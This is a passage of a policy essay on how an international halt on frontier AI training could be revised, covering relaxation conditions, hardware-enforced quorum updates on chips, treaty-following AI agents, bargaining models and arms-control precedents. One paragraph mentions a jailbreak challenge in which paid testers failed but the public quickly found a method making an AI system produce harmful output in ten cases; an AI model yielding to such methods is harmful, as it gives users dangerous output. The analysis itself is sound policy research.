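The parties could also set *relaxation conditions* at the start, which must be met before the halt's limits are loosened. Scher and colleagues suggest several, including strong controls on misuse, a global development project under international monitoring, and a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They leave the details open. They also warn that leaders may come to fear a secret project so much that they would rather abandon the agreement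 and build superintelligence themselves.

Finke uses his own judgement to grade the main types of condition on four criteria. He ranks accuracy as the most important, meaning whether the condition tracks the real risk even when companies spend heavily to satisfy its wording or opponents of AI try to keep it unmet. He then ranks how much sovereignty the condition leaves to each state, how easily the parties can verify it, and whether it has worked in earlier treaties.

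| Type of condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
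| Parties specify the condition later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only type with a high grade for accuracy. It is hard to turn into a test. The parties could ask a council of experts whether the risk has fallen far enough, but governments may weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the experts and resent being overruled. The parties could instead list open research problems and loosen the cap when researchers solve them.

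One of Finke's examples shows how a practical test can mislead. Developers paid testers to find a single method that would make an AI system produce harmful output in ten cases. After 3,000 hours, none had succeeded in all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have loosened the cap too early.

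The easier tests have their own weaknesses. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause AI incidents on purpose. And if the condition required a particular state to join a global AI project, that state could keep the halt in force by staying out.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The halt would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it that covered rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to agree to these conditions. If they failed to, they could agree on a two-year extension or end the halt. Finke wants the states to decide because he expects them to disagree about the risk, and he thinks an organisation acting alone might choose conditions that were too lax or too strict. If unanimity looked unlikely, the treaty could name a subset of signatories whose agreement would be enough.

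The expiry date is a weakness because a single state could end the halt in year five by rejecting both the conditions and the extension. The September draft has no expiry date, so the same refusal would leave the halt in place.

The danger is greater when renewal seems less likely. In the repeated game described earlier, a payoff next year is worth a fraction *d* of the same payoff this year. Suppose that a renewed halt would last permanently, that both states would race without renewal, and that cheating in the final year would rule out renewal. A state then does at least as well by halting through the final year as by cheating if the chance of renewal is at least (1 − *d*)/(2*d*). That minimum is one in eight when *d* is 0.8 and one in two when *d* is 0.5. Impatient governments would therefore need to be fairly confident of renewal well before the vote.

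The four proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | Tighten the cap | Loosen the cap | End the halt | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | Planned agency | Planned agency, on evidence of safety | No special rule, so all parties | One state, 6 months' notice |
| If Anyone Builds It, September 2025 | Council majority, if the cap is a definition | Council majority, if the cap is a definition | All parties | One state, 12 months' notice, giving up its chips |
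| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Technical body, unless a Council member vetoes; its head alone for 30 days | Technical body, unless a Council member vetoes | Both Council members | One state, 12 months' notice, losing the capacity to build superintelligence |
| Finke, 2026 | No special rule, so all parties | All parties agree on conditions, which then have to be met | Lapses after 5 years unless the parties agree on conditions or an extension | One state, 4 months' notice |

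### A quorum inside the chip

These rules work only if governments obey them. Some engineers want to build the joint right of revision into the hardware, so that a state could not loosen the limits on its own chips. Their proposal is called *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEG. Each AI chip would carry a small extra processor that checks the chip's work against a set of rules, inside a sealed casing that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. Petrie and Aarne (2025) set out several designs in *Part II* of a three-part report on the idea, aiming for one that data centres could install by 2027.

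Phones already use a related method, installing new system software only if the manufacturer has signed it with a secret cryptographic key. FlexHEG would replace the manufacturer with a *quorum*, a set number of key-holders whose approval makes a change valid. For example, if three blocs of states held keys and wanted to raise the cap on every chip, they would need enough approvals to form a quorum.

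1. Engineers write the new rules into the processor's built-in software.
2. A standard calculation reduces the file to a short code called a hash. Changing anything in the file changes the hash.
3. Each bloc that agrees signs the hash with its secret key.
4. A data centre loads the file and the signatures onto its chips. This can happen without an internet connection.
5. The processor calculates the hash for itself and checks each signature against the list of authorised key-holders. It ignores signatures from anyone else and counts each key-holder only once.
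6. If the count reaches the required number, the processor accepts the new rules. If not, the old rules stay in force.

The list of key-holders and the required number of signatures are part of the software, so an update can change them. If the three blocs all sign, they can add a fourth key-holder or lower the required number to two. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the requirements for such chips, Dalrymple (2025) called for "a quorum to change the quorum". One country or a few could then start the system and admit others later without making new chips. But if any two of three blocs could change every rule, they could remove the third from the list. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for major changes than for small adjustments to a number, much as the September draft protects its voting rules.

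Dalrymple also wanted updates to be able to rule out some future policies permanently, so that the key-holders could make credible promises about what they would never do. The designers would have to make part of the checking software impossible for later updates to change. They might, for example, guarantee every chip owner a minimum level of computing power that no quorum could take away. But nobody could then repair a security flaw in the permanent part without the users' cooperation. Some promises, such as never putting a particular state at a disadvantage, are also hard to express in code.

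A simpler version is a ratchet, which lets the rules change in only one direction. In *Part III* of the same report, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss rules that could only become more permissive. Such rules would suit a halt that started very strict and added exceptions as researchers showed them to be safe, but the parties could not tighten the rules again if they made a mistake. A ratchet that only tightened would be close to the irrevocable halt discussed earlier.

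### Who has to sign, and what happens if nobody does

In the basic design that Aarne and Petrie favour, every key-holder, or "approver", must sign a new rule. They expect the approvers to be major states or blocs. Unanimity makes it difficult for one group to use the chips against another. They add that it also leaves the decision with the approver most willing to take risks, because that approver can block a restriction that the others want. This is true when the rules start out loose, but in a halt that starts strict, the most cautious approver decides because it can block any loosening.

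The alternative to unanimity is to require *k* votes out of *n*. This is faster, but a powerful state would worry that the others might combine against it, for instance by slowing down the type of chip it uses most. To block a change alone, a state needs more than *n* − *k* votes. If a change takes seven of ten votes, a state needs four to block it, since with three it could not stop the other seven from passing the change. Aarne and Petrie give the figure as *n* − *k*, which is one vote too few. They expect major states to insist on enough votes for a veto, so the system would end up close to unanimity for those states.

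A right to refuse a revision means little if data centre operators can ignore the rules. If operators could decline updates, they would install those that loosened the limits and skip those that tightened them. So Aarne and Petrie make each set of rules expire after a limited time, such as three months, and the chip then needs a new set. The parties must therefore decide what the chips should do if nobody signs new rules in time.

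| When the rules expire | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The chips stop | Advanced AI needs every approver's continuing consent | One approver can threaten to shut down everybody's chips |
| Some approvers can extend the old rules | A disagreement leaves the existing limits in force | An approver may secretly extend looser rules for its own chips |
| The chips fall back to a basic set of permitted uses | A state loses less if the others outvote it | Hard to build, and flaws are hard to repair |

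The basic design requires unanimity for new rules but lets a majority extend existing ones. That works for three or more approvers, but not for a two-member body like the Council in the November draft. There a majority means both members, so either could let everyone's chips expire by refusing to extend the rules. If one signature were enough, either member could agree to a stricter cap and then secretly keep its own chips on the old one. Chips that reported which version of the rules they were running would make this harder, though a government could claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit. Signing devices could also number every update and refuse to approve two for the same period, but the engineers still have to work out the details.

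Another possibility is to treat research chips differently from chips that run existing systems. Without a current signature, research chips would stop working, while the others would fall back to a basic set of permitted uses. Hospitals and companies could keep using AI during a dispute, but nobody could develop more capable systems until all the approvers agreed. Of the hardware options, this comes closest to ensuring that the parties can revise the halt only together.

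Leaving would be slow as well. A state could not rewrite the rules on its existing chips, but a state with its own chip industry could make new chips without the extra processor. Building a large stock of them would take time, so the other states would have something like a notice period whether or not the state announced its plans.

### When the hardware makes defection worse

Aarne and Petrie tested whether such agreements would hold with a simple model of two blocs. Cooperation is worth 1 to each bloc, winning an unrestricted race is worth *V*, and losing is worth nothing. The race carries a risk *r* of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing, and the bloc that defects first wins with probability *q* if there is no catastrophe. Defection is therefore worth *V* × (1 − *r*) × *q* on average, and each bloc does better by staying in the agreement if this value is below 1.

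For their main example, they set *V* at 1.5 and the risk *r* at 10 per cent. They chose that risk partly because the median researcher in a 2023 survey of 2,778 put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent or more, and they assumed the figure would be higher without international coordination. With these numbers, defecting is better than cooperating only if the defector has at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. If winning were worth twice as much as cooperation, the threshold would fall to about 56 per cent.

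They also state that cooperation is stable, whatever the defector's chance of winning, if the risk of catastrophe is greater than 1/*V*. Their own inequality, however, gives a threshold of 1 − 1/*V*. The two agree when *V* is 2, but if winning is worth 4, the required risk is 75 per cent, not 25 per cent. The corrected condition is therefore harder to meet when governments value winning very highly and easier when they don't. At a *V* of 1.5, any risk above a third is enough.

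The assumption that losing a race is as bad as a catastrophe also makes cooperation look safer, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. Most states would rather fall under a rival's power than be destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold in the main example would drop from 74 to 68 per cent.

Joint revision has a drawback in the model. Under an agreement that relies only on monitoring, a bloc that detects cheating can release its own chips at once, so the cheater's chance of winning stays close to 50 per cent and defection is worth about 0.68, well below 1. If the chips enforce the rules and one bloc finds a secret way around them, the honest bloc stays locked in. The cheater might then have a 90 per cent chance of winning, and defection would be worth about 1.2. The cheater could make matters worse by vetoing a repair or refusing to extend the rules on everybody else's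 chips.

Aarne and Petrie think that an agreement based on monitoring would probably be more stable than one that the chips enforce, provided it dealt with the risks themselves. If an agreement based on monitoring alone collapsed, a huge stock of unrestricted chips would be free for a sudden race, and hardware enforcement prevents this. But a joint revision right that binds honest parties but not a skilled cheat is worse than a promise that each side can suspend when the other breaks it. Treaty law already provides a right to suspend after a material breach, but the chips would have to allow suspension too.

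The model also applies to a leading state's decision whether to sign. If the leader had an 80 per cent chance of winning from its current position, racing would be worth 1.08 in the main example, slightly more than cooperation. If the risk of catastrophe were 20 per cent, racing would be worth 0.96, and the leader should join. When racing is worth more than cooperation, the weaker side could offer concessions that made the agreement worth more to the leader.

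### AI agents that follow a treaty

Governments may also run much of their own work through AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states design these agents to obey instructions except when that would violate a particular treaty. If an official told an agent to prepare a training run above the cap, the agent would refuse. The paper calls such an agreement an "AI-guiding treaty". It covers agents that states deploy and leaves those of private companies for later work.

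With AI agents restricted from doing forbidden work, a state could make a promise about its future conduct without opening all its activities to foreign inspectors. Other states would still need evidence that the agents obeyed the restriction and that the government had no unrestricted ones. But a government that depended on such agents would find it harder to cheat, because it would need people or unrestricted systems to do the forbidden work.

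Joint revision then depends on which text the agents follow. Suppose the technical body in the November draft uses its emergency power to lower the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²³ operations for 30 days. An agent that followed only the original text would keep helping with a run of 5 × 10²³ operations. If an agent instead accepted any new text from its own government, that government could release itself by supplying a looser one. To preserve the joint right, the agent would need proof that the required parties had approved an amendment before accepting it. The quorum signatures proposed for chips could provide that proof.

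Reinterpretation is harder to handle in this way. *Treaty-Following AI* considers having agents apply the Vienna Convention's ordinary rules for reading treaties. Article 31 requires an interpreter to take account of the parties' later agreements about what the text means, and of their later practice. Governments don't always put such understandings in a signed document, so an agent might have to judge from speeches and conduct whether the parties had changed their reading of the text. Its own government would control much of the evidence it saw.

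The other option in the proposal is a special body that settles questions of interpretation. The agents could follow its published rulings, which would be easier to check. But a body that decides what "training" means can also tighten or loosen the halt without an amendment, so the parties would have to choose its members and voting threshold as carefully as they choose who may amend the treaty.

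## When consent to revise is given under threat

The case for a joint revision right depended on B being able to refuse a change and keep the halt it signed. But all four published proposals let A leave, so if B refuses a change, the halt continues only if A chooses to stay.

### The threat to leave

In the earlier payoffs, each state gets 3 from the halt and 1 from a race. Suppose that some years later A's researchers find a much better way to train AI systems, and that leaving would now give A 3.5 and B only 0.5. A proposes a revision that lets it train larger systems and gives B limited access to them. The revised agreement is worth 3.6 to A and 1.5 to B. B would rather keep the halt, but if it refuses, A does better by leaving than by staying, and B gets only 0.5. So B signs, and the revision meets the requirement that both parties consent, even though B loses half of what the halt gave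 it.

The threat works because A's *fallback* (what it gets if it leaves or the agreement collapses) has risen above the 3 it gets by staying. If leaving were worth only 2 to A, B could refuse to revise the agreement and A would stay. The joint right therefore protects B only to the extent that leaving is worse for A than staying.

B may not know whether A would leave if refused. Suppose B thinks there is a probability *q* that leaving is worth 3.5 to A, and that otherwise it is worth 2. If B refuses the revision, it gets 0.5 if A leaves and 3 if A was bluffing, which averages 3 − 2.5*q*. Accepting gives B 1.5, so B gives in if *q* is above 0.6. A has a reason to bluff, because it prefers the revision to the halt whatever leaving is worth to it.

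The revision also lowers the two states' combined payoff, which is 6 under the halt, 5.1 under the revised agreement and 4 if A leaves. If B could transfer 0.6 to A in return for staying, perhaps through trade concessions, A would have 3.6 and B 2.4, and the cap would remain in force. B would be better off than under the revised agreement, and A no worse off. But a state that has received such a transfer once has a reason to threaten again.

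International law gives B little help. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the United Nations Charter. A threat to use a lawful withdrawal clause is not a threat of force. At the conference that adopted the Convention, some governments wanted the article to cover economic and political pressure as well, but the conference instead adopted a separate declaration condemning such pressure.

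Governments do use exit in this way. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) describes how the United States gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention, which sets airlines' liability for accidents on international flights. After getting the liability rules it wanted, the United States withdrew the notice before it took effect. In the 1990s the United States and the European Communities left the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which gave developing countries special benefits, and joined the new World Trade Organization, whose members had to accept a broad package of obligations that favoured American and European interests. A developing country that refused would have kept its old benefits, but in an agreement without its biggest customers. Like B, it had to choose between two outcomes worse than what it had.

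The obvious remedy is to keep A's fallback low, for example with rules that take a departing state's chips or hardware that stops working without other states' signatures. B can also improve its own fallback. If it kept enough researchers and chips ready to resume work that A's departure left it with 1 instead of 0.5, A would have to offer it more than 1. But staying ready to race would look much like preparing to cheat.

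### How growing computing power shifts the bargain

A halt on training does not necessarily stop countries from building data centres. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses an economic model to show how this can gradually remove the reasons to stay in an agreement. The model has a leading country and a follower six months behind. During a pause, neither does research to make AI more capable, so the gap between them stays the same, but each country's computing power keeps doubling every six months.

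If the follower secretly resumes, its own research speeds up as its computing power grows. It also picks up methods the leader has already discovered, which closes about 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month. This borrowing supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first, but it fades as the gap narrows. The follower therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, although it is only six months behind. A follower that starts later has more computing power and needs less time.

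Gan then asks whether the two countries would keep cooperating. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, before inspection costs, and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances in secret gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond, and the rival gets 0.6. These payoffs come from assumptions about survival, strategic control and costs, including a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do.

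Inspections deter cheating if they are likely enough to find it before the follower catches up. If they produce an average of *m* findings a month and catching up takes *w* months, the chance of finding a secret programme in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A country caught in time gets a payoff of 1.0, because its rival restarts. Cheating is no better than pausing if *m* is at least 0.383/*w*. Inspections reduce each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will accept a reduction greater than the 1.5 it gains from pausing, so *m* cannot exceed about 0.056. An inspection rate can meet both limits only if catching up takes at least 6.89 months.

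| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Value of pausing, after inspection costs | Value of racing | Gain from staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.638 | 1.0 | 0.638 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.299 | 1.0 | 0.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.044 | 1.0 | 0.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.699 | 1.0 | −0.301 |

The catch-up time falls below the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, each country would rather race than pay for enough inspections to make the pause safe. In the model, the value of racing, the fallback, stays at 1.0 while the agreement loses value, but only the difference between the two matters for bargaining.

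When the two countries have the same stakes, neither can extract much from the other, since at month 18 each would lose only 0.044 if the pause ended. The agreement is more likely to collapse than to become unfair. Extortion requires unequal stakes, as in one of Gan's variations, where the leader would have 60 per cent of the control after a race and cooperation lasts only until month 2.9. Gan does not model renegotiation, but we can calculate from the payoffs that at that date the follower is indifferent between pausing and racing, while the leader still gains 0.24 from the pause. The follower, though weaker, therefore has the better threat, because it has less to lose. It could threaten to leave unless the leader paid more of the inspection costs or made some other concession worth up to 0.24.

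In the model, a country that openly refuses to continue gets 1.0, since its rival can race too, while a country that runs a successful secret programme gets 3.2. An open exit is a powerful threat only if the other side cannot restart quickly. The last safe date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8 if the countries need one month to restart, and to month 10.9 if they need two. Fixed rules on response times therefore become less adequate as the pause goes on. A promise to find cheating within a year would be enough at the start, but a follower that started cheating in month 12 would overtake the leader in 8.61 months.

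Some joint revisions would prolong cooperation. Halving the cost of inspections keeps cooperation worthwhile until month 31.8. If both countries commit to the same amount of safety research and let each other verify it, the pause becomes less risky, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. Cooperation becomes less worthwhile over time only because computing power grows, so a halt that also froze the number of chips would stop the decline. A joint right to tighten the terms is useful because negotiators are unlikely to set the right inspection budget years in advance.

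The dates deserve little confidence, though the direction of the change is more robust. Gan says that no evidence guides the values given to survival and strategic control, and the date is very sensitive to some inputs. The countries never agree to pause if inspections cost twice as much, or if the follower has as much computing power as the leader. The model also counts being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. But in its main example, a follower that cheats from the beginning overtakes the leader, and the leader still restarts on schedule and is first to reach AI better than the best human experts, at month 39.6.

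Restarting is the main punishment for cheating, so deterrence also depends on the honest country being willing to restart. In the basic example it is willing, since restarting gives it 1.0 and waiting gives 0.6. But that example assumes a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe if both race, while in the part of the model that simulates AI development, the risk is 80 per cent for a race from the start of the pause. At that level the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breakout, so the follower is not deterred, however much inspection there is. Safety research makes the threat to restart credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation then works only until month 10.4.

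### Waiving a sanction

Milder sanctions have the same weakness when the victim can agree to cancel them. Suppose A breaks the cap and gains 1. The agreement provides for trade restrictions in response, which would reduce A's payoff by 2 and B's by 1. If B imposes them, A ends up 1 worse off than if it had complied, so the sanction looks strong enough to deter cheating.

Once B has discovered the breach, though, A can propose an amendment that cancels the restrictions. Both would prefer this, since A would be better off by 2 and B by 1. A can foresee this before it cheats, so it expects to gain 1 from cheating instead of losing 1. The amendment follows every rule for revision, but it removes the deterrent.

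One remedy is a sanction that benefits the state imposing it. A could place a deposit worth 2 with a bank, which would pay it to B if A broke the cap. B would then lose 2 by waiving the sanction, so A would have to pay B at least 2 for a waiver and would be no better off than if B had enforced the rule. Waiving the sanction would no longer produce a saving for the two to divide. But B would now profit from accusing A, so someone other than B has to decide whether A broke the cap.

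The parties could instead let a third party, such as an international agency, control the sanction, so that A and B cannot cancel its decision. This works if the agency, unlike the man who held the bet in Schelling's example, has no reason of its own to be lenient. The agency cannot easily force B to apply trade restrictions that hurt B's own companies, but it could more easily hold a deposit.

The agreement could also forbid any revision while a breach remains open, so that A would have to return to compliance and bear the sanction before negotiating new terms. But the parties could repeal this rule, or declare the breach closed, unless doing so also required the consent of a state that gains nothing from the waiver. A complete ban could also do harm if a state outside the agreement started to catch up during the dispute, so it would be safer to freeze only the sanction and the limit that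 A broke. Of these remedies, the deposit seems the most reliable, because it removes B's reason to waive the sanction, while the others only make a waiver harder.

### Changing the meaning without changing the text

A party can sometimes reinterpret an agreement instead of leaving it or asking for consent to revise it, as the Reagan administration tried to do with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. Article V banned the development and testing of space-based systems. In a statement accompanying the treaty, the two sides agreed that if anyone created defences that used "other physical principles", such as lasers, the parties would discuss specific limits and agree on an amendment.

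In October 1985 Robert McFarlane, President Reagan's national security adviser, announced that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States to develop and test newer systems such as lasers, even in space. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, defended this reading partly with classified records of the negotiations. Under the older reading, the United States needed Soviet consent to test a space-based laser, but under the new one it needed consent only to deploy it. The American government was claiming a unilateral right to do something that had required a joint decision.

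The Soviet government rejected the claim, as did Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiating team. Reagan called the new reading justified but said that his missile defence programme would keep to the older one. Congress later barred spending on tests that the older reading prohibited, and in 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to that reading. Congress probably did more to prevent the change than Soviet objections.

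The attached statement had left room for reinterpretation because it left future technology to later talks. An AI halt would have the same problem with training methods not yet invented. Drafters could reduce it by stating that a new method counts towards the cap until the parties agree otherwise, so a party wanting to use the method has to ask. They could also give all parties the same negotiating record, so that no government could later rely on secret documents. The US Senate tried a domestic remedy in 1988, when it approved a treaty on intermediate-range missiles on condition that the government keep to the interpretation the president and the Senate shared at the time.

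### How five arms treaties changed

Arms control is the closest comparison, because these treaties also limited weapons that each side feared the other might build.

| Treaty | What the parties changed together | What one party did alone |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Extended the pause in battleship building in 1930 | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone in 1936 |
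| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Made the treaty permanent in 1995 | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 and again in 2003 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Halved the number of permitted defence sites in 1974 | The United States reinterpreted it in 1985 and left in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Left the ban on missiles unchanged | The United States accused Russia of a breach and left in 2019 |
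| New START, 2010 | Extended it by five years in 2021 | Russia suspended its participation in 2023 |

Most of the joint changes did not benefit one side at the other's expense. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union each gave up the right to a second missile defence site that neither had built. The 2021 extension of New START, which capped long-range nuclear weapons, kept equal limits in place. Nothing suggests that either side agreed to these changes under pressure.

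The Washington treaty had set Japan's battleship tonnage at three-fifths of the British or American total. In 1934 Japan demanded equality, and when the others refused, it gave the required two years' notice. Notice from one party ended the treaty for all five. This clause was unusually favorable to the party that wanted to leave, because the others needed a new agreement to keep the limits among themselves.

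In 2001 the United States asked Russia to join it in setting aside the ABM Treaty. Russia refused, and the United States gave six months' notice under a "supreme interests" clause like the one in the September 2025 AI draft. President Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, since Russia had far more warheads than the planned defences could stop. Unlike B in the example, Russia could refuse without endangering its security. The day after the treaty ended, it responded by declaring itself free of START II, an agreement on long-range nuclear missiles that had not yet entered into force.

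North Korea's threat was more successful. In March 1993 it gave the three months' notice required to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then, after talks with the United States, suspended its withdrawal one day before the notice period ended. In 1994 the two countries agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. When that deal broke down, North Korea announced in January 2003 that it needed to give only the one remaining day of notice. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. If a state can pause a notice period and later resume it, it can keep a threat to withdraw ready for years.

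The INF Treaty banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of breaking it, but stayed in for another five years. In February 2019 it suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended its own obligations. Leaving was a weak punishment because it freed Russia to build openly what it had allegedly built in secret. The breach may not have been the only reason for leaving, since American officials also complained that China, which was not a party, had many such missiles.

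Russia's suspension of New START raised a different difficulty, because the treaty had no clause allowing suspension. Russia said it would respect the warhead limits but would no longer take part in inspections or exchange data. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and stopped sharing some information itself. The treaty expired in February 2026, after the only extension it allowed. In Gan's model, losing inspections could end an AI halt even if both sides kept their promises about training, because neither could be confident that the other was keeping them.

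These five treaties cannot show how often states leave agreements, because governments and historians pay more attention to dramatic exits than to agreements that stay in force. All five also concerned military power, where the temptation to leave is unusually strong.

### How often states leave

Helfer collected a broader record, of multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations. Between 1945 and 2004, states joined such treaties 32,021 times and left them 1,547 times, or about five exits for every hundred ratifications. Only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5 per cent, had lost a member through a formal exit, although from 1975 a state left one about every ten days.

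These figures are only loosely relevant to a halt. They exclude treaties between two states, such as the ABM Treaty, for which Helfer says exits are much more common. They include routine exits, such as a government leaving an outdated agreement because it has joined a newer version. They also exclude threats to leave, which Helfer considers a significant undercount. For example, they omit the American notice to quit the Warsaw Convention because the United States withdrew the notice, but that kind of pressure could make a joint right worthless.

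The length of the notice period matters as well as the number of exits. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, found that most of the 86 agreements they surveyed required more notice than Finke's four months. Helfer (2019) reports in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* that Koremenos later found longer notice periods to be more common in treaties with an enforcement problem, where each party is tempted to cheat. A halt has that problem, but so did the nuclear treaties in the table, and they required only three or six months. Their members presumably valued being able to leave quickly in an emergency more than being protected from another member's quick exit, and governments might feel the same about AI.

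### Why allow exit at all

Forbidding withdrawal would be the simplest way to prevent a right to leave from turning a joint right to revise into a unilateral one. The usual objection is that fewer states would then sign. Helfer argues that a withdrawal clause works like insurance against an agreement that turns out badly, so more states join, and they may accept stricter obligations. Once the agreement is in force, however, states may use the clause opportunistically, and others invest less in an agreement that they expect to lose. Conditions on withdrawal that are too strict can also backfire, by preventing an agreement or by leading states to break it when compliance becomes too burdensome.

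There is a similar argument about environmental treaties. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (Peacock et al., 2020) builds on earlier theories that withdrawal clauses, especially ones with long notice periods, reduce the incentive to leave the work to other states, since notice gives those states time to respond.

The payoffs give a rough idea of whether B should accept an exit clause. Suppose A has a 40 per cent chance of signing a halt that nobody can leave and a 70 per cent chance of signing one with an exit clause. B gets 3 from a halt that holds, and both sides get 1 without a halt. The strict halt is then worth 1.8 to B on average. Suppose also that, in 30 per cent of the flexible halts it signs, A later uses the exit clause to force B down from 3 to 1.5. The flexible halt is still worth about 2.1 to B on average. B should prefer the strict version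 only if the chance of such a threat is above 57 per cent. The result depends on how much the clause increases the chance of signing, and nobody knows that for AI.

The states most likely to insist on an easy exit may also be the most likely to use it. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (Meyer 2010) analyses how states reach agreement with a rising power by making concessions on how hard it is to leave. A country that expects to catch up in AI would want leaving to be easy, and the others might agree to get its signature. If it did catch up, the others would be in B's position.

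A ban on withdrawal would not necessarily keep a determined state in the agreement. In the 1950s, several Soviet allies left United Nations bodies that had no withdrawal clause, and Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965. Helfer notes that they came back within a few years, and that the organisations treated them as members that had been temporarily absent. Such an absence is tolerable in a cultural or health organisation, but a state that left an AI halt for three years could return with a lead that the others could not reverse.

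Domestic law could provide some of the protection. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty without a vote in Congress. In South Africa, a court ruled in 2017 that the government could not give notice of leaving the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and the government cancelled its notice. If every party to a halt had to win a public vote in its legislature before leaving, leaving would take longer and threats to leave would be less believable. But the rule would restrain some parties much more than others, because a government with a reliable majority would face little delay and a one-party state almost none.

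## When the parties revise the deal at others' expense

A state that can threaten to leave may push another party into a bad revision. But a revision that every party signs willingly can also do harm, because the harm may fall on someone whose consent they don't need. The *revising coalition* is the group of parties whose combined consent is enough to change the agreement. A *collusive revision* is a change that every member of this coalition wants and that harms others or defeats the agreement's purpose.

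Suppose a third state, C, joins the earlier game, which could be a party with no vote on revisions or a state outside the agreement. A and B agree to loosen the cap in a way that suits them both.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Joint revision | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2 | 5 |

A and B gain half a point each, so both consent. C loses 5 points, and the total falls from 9 to 5.

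Under a joint rule, B's veto guarantees it the 3 points it would get from an irrevocable halt, but C has no veto and gets whatever A and B choose. The vetoes protect A and B from each other, and neither has a reason to use its veto when both want the same thing.

C might try to pay A and B to keep the cap. If it gave them 0.6 each, they would have 3.6 each and C would have 1.8, which is much better than the −2 it would otherwise get. But such a payment, like B's to A in the earlier example, would invite further threats.

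### Collusion, mistakes and disappointment

Some harmful joint revisions are honest mistakes. Suppose scientists in A and B wrongly conclude that larger systems are safe, the two governments raise the cap, and all three states, including A and B, end up at −2. Better evidence would have helped more than a rule against collusion. Other revisions disappoint outsiders without harming them. If the change gives A and B 3.5 each and leaves C at 3, C may be unhappy because it had hoped for a share of new medicines, but it is no worse off than under the halt.

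We can separate these cases by asking whether A and B would still have agreed to the revision if they had been required to compensate everyone they expected it to harm. In the table, A and B together gain 1 point and C loses 5, so they would not have agreed. In the mistaken case, they expected no one to lose, so they would have.

This test depends on what governments believe, which outsiders cannot easily observe. Governments can also avoid commissioning the study that would show who gets hurt. President Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. If he lifted a halt because he believed that, and was wrong, he would be mistaken, not colluding, but C would suffer just as much. Safeguards that require proof of bad motives would therefore miss many harmful revisions.

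### Who pays when the limits loosen

A and B may resume development together and take most of the benefit, while everyone shares the risk. Suppose that keeping the halt is worth 3 to each of A, B and C. Resuming safely is worth 5 each to A and B but only 3.5 to C, and a catastrophe is worth −17 to each of them. A and B gain from resuming if the risk of catastrophe is below 9.1 per cent, but C gains only if it is below 2.4 per cent. At a risk of 5 per cent, the expected value of resuming is 3.9 each for A and B and about 2.5 for C, who would be better off under the halt.

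The same gap appears in models that include no outsiders. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers racing for a large prize. A developer who skips safety precautions works *s* times as fast but has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its own benefits. When the prize is much larger than the income along the way, two careless developers do better together than two careful ones if *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*. In the main examples *s* is 1.5, so the threshold is a one-in-three chance of disaster.

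Han and colleagues treat unsafe development as good for social welfare when the risk of disaster is below 33 per cent, and they favour voluntary pledges partly because developers can decline them when the risk is low. But their payoffs include no losses for anyone other than the developers. If a disaster also caused outsiders losses worth nine times the prize, the threshold would fall to 3.3 per cent. At any risk between those two figures, two developers who could revise a safety pledge together would both gain by dropping it, while everyone else would face large losses.

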